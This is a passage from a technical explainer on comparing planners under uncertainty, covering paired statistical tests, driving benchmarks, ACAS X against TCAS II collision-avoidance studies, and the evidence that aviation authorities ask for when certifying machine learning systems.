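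Measuring one part of the model, such as the errors in distance readings, is more practical than measuring crashes. At ten readings a second, a fleet of 100 cars driving nonstop would record a billion distance readings in 12 days. An error that occurs once in 10 million readings would appear about 100 times. But each reading must be compared with a second, more accurate measurement, and data from 12 days in July would not cover driving in snow.

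## How can two planners be compared fairly under uncertainty?

A fair comparison tests both planners on the same scenarios, with the same random events, using measures chosen in advance. The result holds only for that mix of scenarios, and a different mix can change which planner performs better. The best-documented case is the comparison of ACAS X with TCAS II, the collision avoidance system that most airliners carry today.

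### Measures that disagree

In an invented test, a car scores 100 points for a quick drive and 90 for a slow one. It scores 40 if it passes within a metre of a parked car and 0 if it hits the parked car. Coming within a metre breaks a safety rule. Planner A is quick in 97% of drives and passes too close in the other 3%. Planner B is slow in 99% of drives and hits the parked car in the other 1%.

There are three common ways to compare them:

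- expected return, the average score over all drives
- violation probability, the share of drives that break the safety rule
- conditional value at risk, or CVaR, the average score in the worst share $\alpha$ of drives

If $q(u)$ is the score that separates the worst share $u$ of drives from the rest, then

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha = \frac{1}{\alpha}\int_0^\alpha q(u)\,du.$$

| Measure | Planner A | Planner B | Better |
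|---|---|---|---|
| Expected return | 98.2 | 89.1 | A |
| Violation probability | 3% | 1% | B |
| CVaR, worst 5% of drives | 64 | 72 | B |
| CVaR, worst 1% of drives | 40 | 0 | A |

Violation probability counts a near miss and a crash the same. Expected return accounts for severity, but only through the points someone assigned. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) averages over the worst drives, and here which planner scores better depends on how many of those drives are included. CVaR also needs a lot of data, because the worst 1% of 10,000 drives is only 100 drives.

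Anyone who chooses the measure after seeing this table can make either planner come out ahead. Expected return also favors some planners. Dynamic programming finds the policy with the highest expected return for a given model and reward function, so if the test uses the same model and reward function, no other planner can achieve a higher expected return.

### Safety against progress

One planner Pareto-dominates another if it is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. If one planner is safer and the other is faster, neither dominates, and the choice depends on how much delay a given reduction in risk is worth.

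For collision avoidance, the usual safety measure is the risk ratio:

$$R = \frac{\sum_i w_i\, P_i(\text{near mid-air collision with the system})}{\sum_i w_i\, P_i(\text{near mid-air collision without it})},$$

where $w_i$ is the weight of encounter $i$, which reflects how common that kind of encounter is. A ratio of 5% means five near mid-air collisions with the system for every 100 without it. The five include any that the system causes. The other main measure is how often the system alerts pilots.

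*Collision Risk and Operational Impact of Speed Change Advisories* (2022) plots collision risk against operational impact for systems that tell pilots to change speed, direction or altitude. Speed advice used alone had risk ratios 6 to 69 times as high as those of the other kinds and produced three to four times as many alerts, so it was worse on both measures. It also missed the International Civil Aviation Organization's risk ratio targets of 18% when the intruder has no collision avoidance system and 4% when it does.

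Most planners have settings that improve one performance measure but worsen another. For example, a collision avoidance system can alert earlier, which prevents more collisions but bothers more pilots. Comparing planners at a single setting each can therefore mislead, because the planner that looks safer may just be tuned to alert more. It is fairer to vary each planner's settings and compare collision risks at equal alert rates.

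### The same scenarios for both planners

Here is another invented test, in which two planners face the same 10,000 scenarios. A fails 30 times and B fails 20 times.

| | B succeeds | B fails |
|---|---|---|
| A succeeds | 9,968 | 2 |
| A fails | 12 | 18 |

If we ignore the pairing and treat the results as two independent samples, the difference in failure rates is 0.1 percentage points and its standard error is 0.07. That gives

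$$z = \frac{0.0010}{\sqrt{2 \times 0.0025 \times 0.9975 / 10{,}000}} \approx 1.4,$$

and a difference at least this large would occur by chance about 16% of the time between equally good planners.

But the 18 scenarios that defeated both planners tell us nothing about which is better, and neither do the 9,968 that both handled. That leaves 14 scenarios in which only one planner failed. If the planners were equally good, each of these would be as likely to go one way as the other, like a coin toss. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 12 to 2, in either direction, is

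$$p = 2 \times \frac{1 + 14 + 91}{2^{14}} \approx 0.013.$$

This is the exact form of McNemar's test. Without pairing, the testers would have needed about 31,000 scenarios for each planner to get a $p$ this small from the same failure rates.

Testers should also report a confidence interval, because the $p$-value does not show how much worse A is. With pairing, the 95% interval runs from about 3 to 17 extra failures per 10,000 scenarios. Without pairing, it runs from about 4 fewer to 24 more. If A is faster, a buyer may accept 3 extra failures per 10,000 but not 17.

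Pairing works because the results are correlated:

$$\mathrm{Var}(A-B) = \mathrm{Var}(A) + \mathrm{Var}(B) - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(A,B).$$

To keep the correlation high, both planners should also face the same gusts and sensor errors. Simulators produce these from a seed, a number that determines the whole sequence of random draws, but using the same seed for both planners is not always enough. If one planner changes lanes and this makes the simulator draw an extra random number, every later draw shifts by one place and the two drives have different gusts from then on. Giving each source of randomness its own sequence, indexed by time, avoids this.

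Even with the same flight paths, a small difference in sensor errors can greatly change the outcome. *What Matters in the Effectiveness of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems?* (2023), from the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre, describes an encounter in which one of the two crews ignored its advisories. With one set of sensor errors, TCAS II separated the aircraft by 1,380 ft. With another, it gave different advice and they passed 53 ft apart vertically. Over 20 runs of this encounter, TCAS II had 13 near mid-air collisions and ACAS Xa, the ACAS X version for airliners, had 5. A single run per encounter can therefore be misleading, but repeated runs of the same encounter don't count as independent encounters. Analysts should average the runs of each encounter before comparing planners across encounters.

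### Stopping early, and testing many things

Trials on real robots are slow, so researchers are tempted to check the results as they arrive and stop once the difference looks significant. But an ordinary significance test keeps its stated error rate only if they test the results once. If they test ten times at even intervals, each at the 5% level, the chance of wrongly finding a difference between two equal planners rises to about 19%.

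Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*, propose a test called STEP that lets the evaluator check the results after every trial. The evaluator first sets a maximum number of trials, $N$, and a limit on the chance of a false positive, such as 5%. After $n$ trials of each policy, STEP uses only the number of successes for each. Before the first trial, software calculates how likely every possible pair of these totals is if the two policies are equally good, over a range of possible success rates. It then marks as many pairs as it can as points at which to stop, while keeping the total chance of a false positive by trial $n$ below $n/N$ of the limit. During testing, the evaluator only has to look up the current totals to see whether to stop.

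In one experiment, a two-armed robot folded a towel with two versions of a policy, which succeeded in 56% and 92% of 50 trials. STEP, a sequential test, would have stopped after 19 trials of each. In another, two robot policies put a carrot on a plate in 68% and 76% of 100 trials, and neither STEP nor the two other sequential tests reached a decision. Withholding a decision was correct, since an eight-point gap could easily arise by chance with so few trials. STEP's advantage was largest in hard comparisons. For a simulated stacking task with success rates of 0% and 3%, it needed 225 trials, while the other tests needed 329 and 417.

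Snyder and colleagues keep only the totals, so their test cannot benefit from pairing. In simulation, a tester can have both pairing and early stopping by means of an imaginary bet. The tester starts with 1 unit and ignores every scenario in which the planners agree. If only A fails, the stake grows by half, and if only B fails, it halves. As long as A is no worse than B, the stake does not grow on average, so by the argument used earlier for supermartingale certificates, it has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. In the example above, 12 wins and 2 losses give

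$$1.5^{12} \times 0.5^2 \approx 32.$$

The stake must have passed 20 by the 13th disagreement, whatever the order, and the tester could have stopped there and concluded that A is worse. The tester has to fix the direction and size of the bet beforehand.

Comparing many planners, like looking at the results many times, raises the chance of finding a false difference. Ten planners make 45 pairs, and at the 5% level we would expect about two false differences even if all ten were equally good. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of comparisons. The $p$ of 0.013 above would remain significant after correcting for three comparisons but not for four. The same problem and remedy apply when one pair of planners is tested on many measures.

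### What driving benchmarks reward

nuPlan is a widely used benchmark built on recordings of human driving. Its open-loop test compares a planner's intended path with the path the human driver took, and the planner's choices have no effect on what it receives next. In the closed-loop tests, a simulator carries out the plan.

In *Towards learning-based planning* (2024), learned planners scored best in open-loop tests, but the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a simple rule that sets a car's speed from the gap to the car in front, scored highest in closed-loop tests. In closed loop, the learned planners drifted into situations missing from their training data.

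*Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (2023) shows that a planner can match human paths more closely without driving any better. Its rule-based planner, PDM-Closed, uses IDM to propose several ways of following the lane, simulates each briefly, and drives the best one. The researchers then added a network that forecasts the human driver's path. This improved the open-loop score but didn't change how the car drove, because the network adjusts only the later part of each plan, which the planner replaces before the car gets there.

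The closed-loop result has weaknesses too. In nuPlan's reactive test, the surrounding cars also follow a version of IDM, and *Towards learning-based planning* acknowledges that this may give an IDM planner an unfair advantage. Fast planners also face a problem, because objects can suddenly appear in front of the simulated car when it gets ahead of where the human driver was in the recording.

*nuPlan-R* (2025) replaces the rule-based traffic with a learned model of how other drivers react. Learned planners scored clearly higher than on the original benchmark, but rule-based planners did not show the same improvement. Some of the earlier gap between the two seems to have come from the simulated traffic, although learned traffic could favour learned planners just as IDM traffic favours IDM.

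Two other benchmarks involve different compromises. The original version of NAVSIM simulates only the four seconds after each recorded scene, and the other road users follow their recorded paths whatever the car does. A good score therefore doesn't show whether a planner can recover from its own mistakes. In Bench2Drive, planners drive short routes in a computer-generated world, so their actions affect what happens next, but all their camera images are synthetic.

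### Computing time per decision

Planners for partially observable problems differ in when they compute. QMDP, described earlier, does nearly all its computation in advance and then only averages stored scores over the belief. Online solvers, such as POMCP and DESPOT, search through possible actions and observations from the current belief while the system is running. More time hardly helps QMDP, but it lets an online solver search further ahead. QMDP may therefore outperform an online solver under a short time limit and do worse under a longer one, especially when gathering information first leads to better decisions later.

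Extra computing time lets a planner look only slightly further ahead. VerticalCAS has nine advisories, with three possible altitude readings after each, so each additional second of lookahead multiplies the number of cases by 27. There are about 530,000 cases at four seconds and 14 million at five. A computer that checks a million cases a second could look three seconds ahead if given a tenth of a second and four seconds ahead if given one second, but it would need 14 seconds to look five seconds ahead. Practical solvers sample the cases instead of checking them all, which lets them search further ahead but makes each estimate less reliable.

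Testers should therefore run solvers on the same hardware and report performance at several time limits. They should also keep the simulation running while a solver computes. A car at 20 m/s travels 20 m during one second of computation, and a simulator that pauses for the solver leaves out this movement. Memory use also matters, as the size of the VerticalCAS table showed.

### ACAS X against TCAS II

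TCAS II uses rules to choose an advisory. According to *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, it first projects a standard climb and a standard descent to pick a direction, then projects the available advisories in that direction and chooses among them. Many further rules handle noisy sensors and unusual encounters. *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System* (Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson, 2013) reports that version 7.1 contained only a few changes but took nearly six years to develop and validate.

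ACAS X looks up scores in a table computed in advance by dynamic programming, much as in VerticalCAS, and averages them over a set of weighted estimates of where the aircraft are. Developers change its behaviour by changing the penalties in the reward function and computing a new table.

*Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) contains an early comparison on simulated encounters. Holland and colleagues published a retuned version a year later. The most detailed European comparison is EUROCONTROL's *European Airborne Collision Avoidance System (ACAS) Xa Change Proposal (CP)1 validation report* (2022).

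| Comparison | Risk ratio, TCAS II | Risk ratio, ACAS X | Fewer alerts with ACAS X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kochenderfer and colleagues | 9.0% | 4.8% | 40% |
| Holland and colleagues | 3.6% | 1.5% | 59% (50% in one passage) |
| EUROCONTROL | 4.9% | 3.7% to 4.2% | 60% |

ACAS X was better on both measures each time. But the risk ratio for TCAS II itself varies by a factor of 2.5, so comparing figures from different rows makes no sense. Lee and colleagues list reductions in near mid-air collisions of 17% to 54%, depending on the set of encounters.

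Most of the TCAS alerts that ACAS X avoids are unnecessary. In US monitoring data, more than 80% of TCAS alerts occurred during normal operations, and about half occurred when two aircraft were deliberately passing 500 ft apart vertically. ACAS X can avoid alerting in many of these cases. But the 2012 version issued 38% more alerts than TCAS when aircraft approached parallel runways, because its model did not include such approaches.

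ACAS X also started out worse than TCAS on several measures. The first version that Holland and colleagues tested reversed its advice nearly five times as often as TCAS. In one encounter it reversed ten times in 21 seconds and still failed to resolve the conflict. The developers raised the penalty for a first reversal and made the penalty for a second one infinite. After nine rounds of tuning over 15 months, ACAS X reversed its advice about two-thirds less often than TCAS and advised crossing the other aircraft's altitude 53% less often.

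The developers tuned ACAS X on the same sets of encounters that they used to compare it with TCAS, and nobody retuned TCAS. The tuning shows how easy ACAS X is to adjust, but it weakens the final comparison. EUROCONTROL used new encounters based on European radar data and found a 16% to 24% reduction in risk, compared with 59% in 2013. Overfitting may explain part of the difference, but the airspace and the version of ACAS X had also changed.

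### The European results in detail

EUROCONTROL ran both systems on the same 9 million artificial encounters to measure safety, and on 1,628 encounters from radar recordings to count alerts. It used paired tests, including the exact test described above when the systems differed in only a few cases. It looked mainly for measures on which ACAS Xa was worse, and found some.

When both aircraft carried a collision avoidance system and were between about 5,000 and 13,500 ft, ACAS Xa left more near mid-air collisions than TCAS II. Most of the extra ones occurred when both aircraft were climbing or descending and ACAS Xa issued one a level-off advisory on the far side of the other's altitude. The absolute risk was tiny, with a risk ratio below 0.2% for both systems over all altitudes. ACAS Xa also gave no corrective advice in 13 of 86 very close recorded encounters, compared with 2 for TCAS II.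 The acceptance criteria allowed at most 4. Two industry working groups judged this an acceptable trade-off for fewer alerts and a lower collision risk.

So ACAS Xa does not outperform TCAS II in every category. EUROCONTROL recommended accepting it because of the overall gain, which was largest (about 47%) when one pilot ignored the advice. FlightGlobal reports that European law now lets large passenger aircraft carry either system.

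EUROCONTROL chose the direction of its one-sided tests to match the results, which doubles the false positive rate, so a stated confidence of 95% is really 90%. It also ran dozens of tests without correcting for their number. The main findings have a stated confidence above 99% and are fairly reliable, but results near 95% are only suggestive.

### Disputes over the encounters

Near mid-air collisions are so rare that radar recordings contain too few to compare the systems. All the risk ratios therefore come from encounter models, which use statistics from radar data to generate millions of artificial encounters. EUROCONTROL could check its model against recordings only on more common events, and the two did not always agree. For example, ACAS Xa caused 39% more large departures from the planned altitude than TCAS II in the recordings, but 24% fewer in the model. EUROCONTROL trusted the recordings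 in this case, but there are too few recorded near collisions to check the model's estimates of collision risk in the same way.

An earlier dispute shows how much can depend on one assumption. Before ACAS X existed, European and US analysts were studying cases in which TCAS II failed to reverse its advice in time after the other aircraft manoeuvred the wrong way, as happened in the 2002 collision over Überlingen in Germany. In eight such events, the average miss distance was 223 ft vertically and 4,860 ft horizontally. A EUROCONTROL analysis assumed that the aircraft were equally likely to miss by any distance up to these averages, which puts the chance of a near mid-air collision at

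$$\frac{100 \times 500}{223 \times 4860} = 4.6\%.$$

*White Paper on SA01 Near Mid-Air Collision Risk Modeling* (Kuchar, Espindle and colleagues, 2008) points out that if all distances up to a maximum are equally likely, the average is half the maximum. Both sides of the rectangle should therefore be twice as long, which cuts the probability to 1.2%. The paper also reports that very close passes in US radar data were about half as common as an even spread implies. Together, these corrections imply that the European estimate is at least eight times too high. The first correction is simple arithmetic, but the second is less certain because the US data covered close encounters in general and not this particular failure.

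An error in the assumed mix of encounters can change which of two systems appears safer, whereas an error that multiplies every risk by the same factor cancels out of the comparison. For example, if one system fails in 1 of 1,000 simple encounters and 20 of 1,000 complicated ones, and another fails in 3 and 10 respectively, the first is safer overall only if fewer than one in six encounters is complicated.

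Whether ACAS Xa or TCAS II performs better may depend on the type of encounter. *What Matters in the Effectiveness of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems?* simulated pilots who always respond, but with varying delay and force. ACAS Xa had fewer near mid-air collisions than TCAS II in three of the four encounter types and more in the fourth, where aircraft were both turning and changing their vertical speed. The study used a development version of ACAS Xa without satellite-based position reports, and it did not weight the encounters by how common they are, so it cannot show which system is safer in real airspace.

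It also found a bias in the standard method. Validation studies, including EUROCONTROL's, usually simulate each encounter with perfect altimeters and add the altimeter error to the final separation afterwards. But an altimeter error can also change the system's advice, and therefore how the encounter unfolds. For encounters with turns at constant vertical speed, the standard method underestimated the probability of a near mid-air collision by 5% for TCAS II and by 39% for ACAS Xa. It also underestimated the risk in most other encounter types, and by more for ACAS Xa, so it tends to bias the comparison in favor of the newer system.

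Pilot behavior made a much larger difference than the choice of system. With ideal pilots, each system failed in at most 0.4% of encounters that would otherwise have ended in a near mid-air collision. When each crew had a 10% chance of ignoring all advice, the failure rate rose to between 1% and 2.1%.

The rules for when a system may issue alerts can also matter more than the choice of system. In January 2025 an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Washington, DC. The airliner's TCAS II warned of traffic about 20 seconds beforehand, but it gave no instruction to climb or descend because it suppresses such instructions below 900 ft during a descent. Wagner (2026), in *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*, reports the simulations that US accident investigators ran afterwards. ACAS Xa would have given the traffic warning eight seconds earlier, but it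 has the same cut-off for instructions. Lowering that cut-off to 300 ft reduced the simulated risk of a near mid-air collision by more than 90%.

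## What evidence do aviation authorities ask for?

Aviation authorities ask for a calculated failure rate for hardware, but they accept software based on how its developers built and checked it. For machine learning, the European and US authorities also want evidence about the training data and the finished network's performance. So far they have concentrated on functions whose failure a crew can handle. There seems to be no public record of any authority approving a learned policy to fly a civil aircraft by itself.

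### Severity classes and the 10⁻⁹ target

Engineers list the ways in which each function of an aircraft could fail and rate each failure by its worst likely effect. The rating sets the highest acceptable probability of the failure, and normally also the assurance level of any software that could cause it. These are the values for large airliners:

| Severity | Typical effect | Highest probability per flight hour | Software level | DO-178C objectives |
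|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | loss of the aircraft, many deaths | 10⁻⁹ | A | 71 |
| Hazardous | a few serious or fatal injuries | 10⁻⁷ | B | 69 |
| Major | much higher workload, possible injuries | 10⁻⁵ | C | 62 |
| Minor | slightly higher workload | 10⁻³ | D | 26 |
| None | no effect on safety | no limit | E | 0 |

The 10⁻⁹ target comes from old accident records. Airliners once had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and aircraft system failures caused about a tenth of them, or 10⁻⁷ per hour. Regulators assumed that an airliner has about 100 possible catastrophic failures and divided the 10⁻⁷ equally among them. Under a separate rule, no single failure may be catastrophic, however unlikely.

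Engineers can calculate such rates for hardware. If two independent generators each fail once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours. This calculation doesn't work for two copies of a program, because they contain the same faults and fail on the same inputs. Butler and Finelli showed that testing can't establish the rate either.

Authorities therefore do not assign software a failure rate. Safety assessors add up the rates of hardware failures, but for software they check only whether the developers met the objectives for its level. DO-178C warns against inferring a failure rate from a software level.

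An objective is something developers have to demonstrate, for example that the code complies with its requirements. The required test coverage also rises with the level. For example, a line of code might act only if the aircraft is below 900 ft and descending. At level C, the tests only have to run the line. At level B, they must make the whole condition come out both true and false. At level A, they must also show that altitude and descent can each change the result separately, which takes three tests.

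Level A has only nine more objectives than level C, although the failures it guards against have to be 10,000 times rarer. Much of the difference is in who does the checking, since someone other than the developer has to check 30 of the objectives at level A, compared with 5 at level C. The stricter requirements are sensible engineering, but nobody has measured whether they make software 10,000 times as reliable.

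The traces and coverage figures are nearly useless for a neural network, as the VerticalCAS example showed. Cofer (2023), an engineer at Collins Aerospace, says that developers therefore need another way to show that training has not introduced unintended behaviour.

### EASA's levels of automation

EASA sorts AI systems by how much a person hands over to them. EASA (2026) described four levels to a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities:

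| Level | What the AI does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | gathers and analyses information in the background | makes decisions without dealing with the AI |
| 1 | supports a person's perception or decisions | decides and acts |
| 2 | makes some decisions or takes some actions | oversees it and can override it |
| 3 | runs an operation | has little or no part in real time |

These levels are separate from the assurance levels A to E, so a system with little automation can still require strict assurance. VerticalCAS would probably count as Level 1 because it only advises a pilot. But wrong advice can cause a collision, and manufacturers generally develop the avoidance logic of TCAS II to level B.

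### Learning assurance

EASA's main addition to the existing system is learning assurance, which covers the steps between collecting data and installing a trained network. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer) describes the process as W-shaped. Conventional development follows a V, from requirements down to code and back up through testing. EASA adds a second V for data, training and checks on the model.

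The objectives are in the second issue of EASA's concept paper, published in March 2024. In that paper, EASA calls them a first usable set and not yet definitive guidance. Applied to VerticalCAS, the main ones might look like this:

| Evidence | What it could mean for the VerticalCAS networks |
|---|---|
| Operational design domain | state the ranges of altitude, climb rate and time, and that the intruder flies level |
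| Data quality | show that the table's scores are correct and that its grid covers those ranges |
| Performance on independent data | compare the networks with correct scores at points not used in training |
| Generalisation | bound how much more often they choose wrongly in use than in tests |
| Robustness | show that a small altimeter error does not cause an abrupt change of advice |
| Faithful conversion | show that the aircraft's computer gives the same advice as the training computer |

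The first row would be useful straight away, because the declared domain would exclude every intruder that is climbing or descending.

Developers must also document how they produced each version, record data during operation, and explain the network's outputs in a form that suits the user. A pilot needs a brief reason at the right moment, while an investigator needs technical detail.

Generalisation is the most mathematical of these requirements. EASA wants a quantified bound on it. For $n$ independent examples, a standard result holds with 95% confidence:

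$$\text{true error rate} \;\le\; \text{measured error rate} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(20M)}{2n}},$$

where $M$ is the number of networks that the developers could have ended up with by using those examples. If they finish the network first and then test it on a million new examples, $M$ is 1 and the added term is 0.12 percentage points.

If they use the million training examples instead, $M$ has to count every network that training could have produced. VerticalCAS has about 26,000 weights of 32 bits each, so $M$ is $2^{832{,}000}$ and the added term is 54 percentage points. Tighter bounds exist, but they are often still too loose to be useful for large networks. In practice, much of the evidence has to come from the independent test.

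Both calculations also assume that there is no distribution shift, which a controller's own mistakes can cause.

EASA studied these problems in a research project called Machine Learning Application Approval (MLEAP). EASA's *Artificial Intelligence*, which announced the final report, lists three subjects: whether data are representative, whether performance carries over to new data, and whether the model and the training algorithm are robust. According to EASA's *The research objectives and expected outcome*, the researchers surveyed existing methods and tried promising ones on toy problems, then on complex aviation cases.

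*MLEAP Final Report* (Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues, 2024) assesses methods and tools and describes a generic development pipeline that puts the W-shaped process into practice. EASA used the early findings in its 2024 concept paper and is using the rest in its rulemaking. Meanwhile, developers agree on the details with EASA project by project.

### The ceiling at level C

Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA initially accepts machine learning only in parts below levels A and B, and only if developers trained it offline by supervised learning. In supervised learning, a network learns from examples labelled with the right answer.

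Designers may normally develop a part to level C if an independent level A part can contain its failures, even within a function whose failure would be catastrophic. Bezzecchi and colleagues write that a learned part gets no reduction for being one piece of a larger system, although a learned controller behind a verified guard seems to fit the usual rule well. If EASA applies this strictly, an airliner's learned flight controller would stay at level A even behind a guard, and EASA would not accept it. This position gives runtime assurance much less credit than ASTM F3269 does.

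The ceiling matters less on light aircraft because the FAA sets less strict requirements for them. In its guidance for the lightest single-engine piston aeroplanes, the FAA sets the target for catastrophic failures at 10⁻⁶ per flight hour and accepts level C software in systems whose failure could be catastrophic.

### The proposed European rules

EASA published its first proposed rules on AI, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, for public comment on 10 November 2025. The draft sets general specifications for AI assurance, human factors and ethics, partly to carry the EU's AI Act into aviation law. It covers Levels 1 and 2 and both supervised and unsupervised learning, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*. EASA plans to add reinforcement learning later.

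The draft would formally require much of the evidence described above for a learned decision function that advises a pilot or acts under a pilot's supervision, because EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness* terms of reference base the work on the 2024 concept paper. The draft would not cover a function trained by reinforcement learning.

The draft also covers only the general half of the rules. A second proposal is meant to adapt it to each area of aviation, such as aircraft design and air traffic control. In September 2026, AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported that the comment period for the first proposal had closed in March and that EASA had not yet published its replies.

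On 3 June 2026, EASA proposed a third issue of its concept paper, which adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI (which reasons from explicit rules and facts) and Level 3 operations, including ones with no person present (EASA, 2026). The consultation ran until 12 August. The proposed guidance therefore covers learned policies, but it does not bind anyone.

mefby's blog post *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026) summarises the paper's opening chapters. According to the post, EASA accepts that nobody can check every behaviour of a learning system, and aims instead to bound the uncertainty. Developers would declare the conditions a system can handle and show that it stays within them. This declaration would replace the missing trace from requirement to code. For Level 3, the paper describes a separate oversight system that replaces the human supervisor and resembles the monitor in a runtime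 guard.

The same post describes a change that would let an EASA board lower a system's assurance level by one step if the system clearly makes flying safer overall, though never for the most catastrophic failures. A collision avoidance network might then move from level B to level C, which would bring it within the current limit. Regulators have traditionally considered only what happens when a system fails, so this would be the first time they formally credit a system for the accidents it prevents.

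### ED-324/ARP6983

Two standards bodies, EUROCAE in Europe and SAE International in the US, are jointly writing an industry standard for machine learning, ED-324/ARP6983. If the authorities recognise it, as they did DO-178C, a developer could follow one process for approval in both Europe and the US.

The standard groups one or more trained models and the data processing they need into a unit called a machine learning constituent. Developers write requirements for the constituent, manage its data, train and verify it, then build it into ordinary software or hardware under the existing standards. They must also check that the installed model still performs like the trained one.

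SAE International and EUROCAE's slides *ARP6983 / ED-324* (August 2025) limit the first issue of the standard to models that learn offline by supervised learning and then stay fixed, up to level C. The slides give June 2026 as the publication date, but the first ballot had produced about 1,800 comments, and the committee missed that date. EUROCAE's *WG-114* still lists the standard as a draft, with a new target of 31 December 2026.

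The standard will not cover reinforcement learning until its second issue. EUROCAE lists a separate report, due on 30 June 2027, on what the standard lacks for reinforcement learning. That report is only a gap analysis, so usable requirements will probably come later.

Whether a network is in scope depends on how it was trained, not on what it does. The VerticalCAS networks make decisions, but they were trained to copy a table of scores, so they count as supervised learning. A network that learned the same task by trial and error in a simulator would be out of scope, even if it gave identical advice in every state.

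In supervised learning, reviewers can check a fixed set of labelled examples for wrong labels and gaps. In reinforcement learning, the policy generates its own data as it trains, and nobody labels the right action, so reviewers would have to examine the simulator, the reward and the range of situations the policy explored.

A developer could try to get around the restriction by training a policy through reinforcement learning and then training a second network to copy it. The second network's training would technically be supervised, but its labels would be only as good as the first policy. Reviewers can check the VerticalCAS table against the Bellman equation, but they have no comparable way to check the labels produced by most policies trained through reinforcement learning.

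### The FAA's approach

The FAA prefers to start with real applications and write general guidance afterwards. Its 2024 roadmap for AI safety distinguishes "learned" systems, which are fixed after training, from "learning" systems, which keep changing in use. The first approvals will be for learned systems. The FAA also wants early projects to have low criticality, and it regards drones, experimental aircraft and cargo flights as good ways to gain experience.

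A developer with a novel design agrees on the evidence with the FAA in an issue paper, a document specific to that project. In meetings with industry, the FAA has named six properties that a developer should turn into requirements for a trained model, as Bezzecchi and colleagues recount:

- how closely its outputs match the expected ones
- how it behaves inside and outside its operational design domain
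- the statistical error to expect in use
- the confidence in that estimate
- how much the output changes when the input changes slightly
- whether the data cover the whole range of valid inputs

All six concern the finished model or its data. The methods described earlier suit some of them. For example, if the inputs are a short list of numbers, a network verifier can prove a limit on how much the output changes.

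The FAA's *Technical Discipline* page on machine learning states that the safety of such systems cannot rely on traditional design assurance. In a set of slides, FAA (2024) lists finding an alternative framework among its research aims. One candidate is Overarching Properties, in which a developer argues for three broad claims instead of meeting dozens of objectives. The claims are that the specification captures what the system should do, that the system meets the specification, and that anything extra in the system is harmless.

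In a report for the FAA, *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*, Paul, Prince and colleagues work through the possible failures of a hypothetical system and the evidence needed for each claim. The system helps align an aircraft with a runway and would need level A, far above the present limit. The report is a worked example, not an approval, and covers only networks trained by supervised learning. Another report published by the FAA, *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), evaluates verification methods for uses such as flight control and collision avoidance, but neither report is FAA policy.

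### Which learned functions have been approved?

The clearest case is a Collins Aerospace function that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot. A small neural network replaces an algorithm that needed much more computation. Collins chose the function because it was low-risk. The pilot decides whether to follow the advice, and the software is level D.

Collins gave the FAA three kinds of evidence: the network's design and operating conditions, its data and training process, and test results against its requirements. The FAA approved an issue paper under which this evidence is an accepted way to meet the rules for several types of equipment. The approval covers only the method, and each product still needs separate approval. The published account comes partly from Collins, where Cofer works.

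The altitude function is an easy test of the method because the older algorithm can presumably provide correct answers to check the network against, as the score table does for VerticalCAS.

A camera system that detects other aircraft is harder to assess, because it has no such reference. The Swiss company Daedalean has been seeking approval for such a system at level C. AIN's *Situational intelligence certifiable AI empowering pilots* (2025) reports that the FAA and EASA were both reviewing a version for aeroplanes, PilotEye, and one for helicopters. PilotEye alerts pilots to traffic such as gliders and birds and works alongside existing equipment.

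In October 2025 AOPA, the US association for private pilots, said PilotEye was still going through certification. Destinus completed its purchase of Daedalean in January 2026, according to Aerospace Testing International's *Destinus completes $225m acquisition of AI avionics firm Daedalean* (2026). There seems to be no public announcement of an approval since.

Both functions give information to a pilot, and neither moves the controls. ACAS X issues commands that crews are expected to follow, but its certified airliner versions use the computed table rather than a network trained to imitate it.

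### Does a good process say anything about rare behaviour?

The FAA is concerned that the draft of ED-324/ARP6983 concentrates on the development process and includes too little about evaluating the model installed on the aircraft. A developer can document every data set and follow every step, and still install a network that fails in a situation missing from the data.

Evaluating the finished model is an improvement, but like any other test, it needs a very large sample to show that failures are rare enough. Suppose a camera network makes no dangerous error on a million independent test images. By the rule of three, its error rate is below about 3 in a million images. At ten images a second, that limit still allows one dangerous error about every nine hours. The target for a major failure, associated with level C, is one in 100,000 hours. A single bad image may do no harm, and the pilot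 may see the other aircraft anyway, but the test does not measure how much either reduces the risk.

Supporters of the draft standard reply that it does not rely on process alone. The slides describe requirements for performance and data quality, along with an ordinary safety assessment of the whole system. They also present the level C ceiling and the ban on learning in flight as protection against what nobody yet understands about the technology. EASA adds in-service monitoring to detect worsening performance or changes in the data.

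This approach is reasonable for a function that suggests a cruising altitude. The regulators do not have to show that the network never fails in a rare situation, because they have limited the effects of a failure. But the protection depends partly on the crew, and EASA warns that people may trust a system too much and that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough. Neither authority has yet said what evidence would be enough for a controller at level A or B.

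Experience in service could eventually provide some of the missing evidence. According to mefby's summary, the proposed third issue of the concept paper allows "shadow operations", in which a system runs on real flights to gather data. If 1,000 airliners each flew 3,000 hours a year with a system in shadow mode, a year without a dangerous output would support a rate below 10⁻⁶ per hour. Supporting a rate below 10⁻⁹ would take the same fleet 1,000 years. If the pilots fly and the system has no control of the aircraft, the data cover the states that the pilots' actions led to, not those that the controller's actions would have produced.

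## What evidence do road vehicle authorities ask for?

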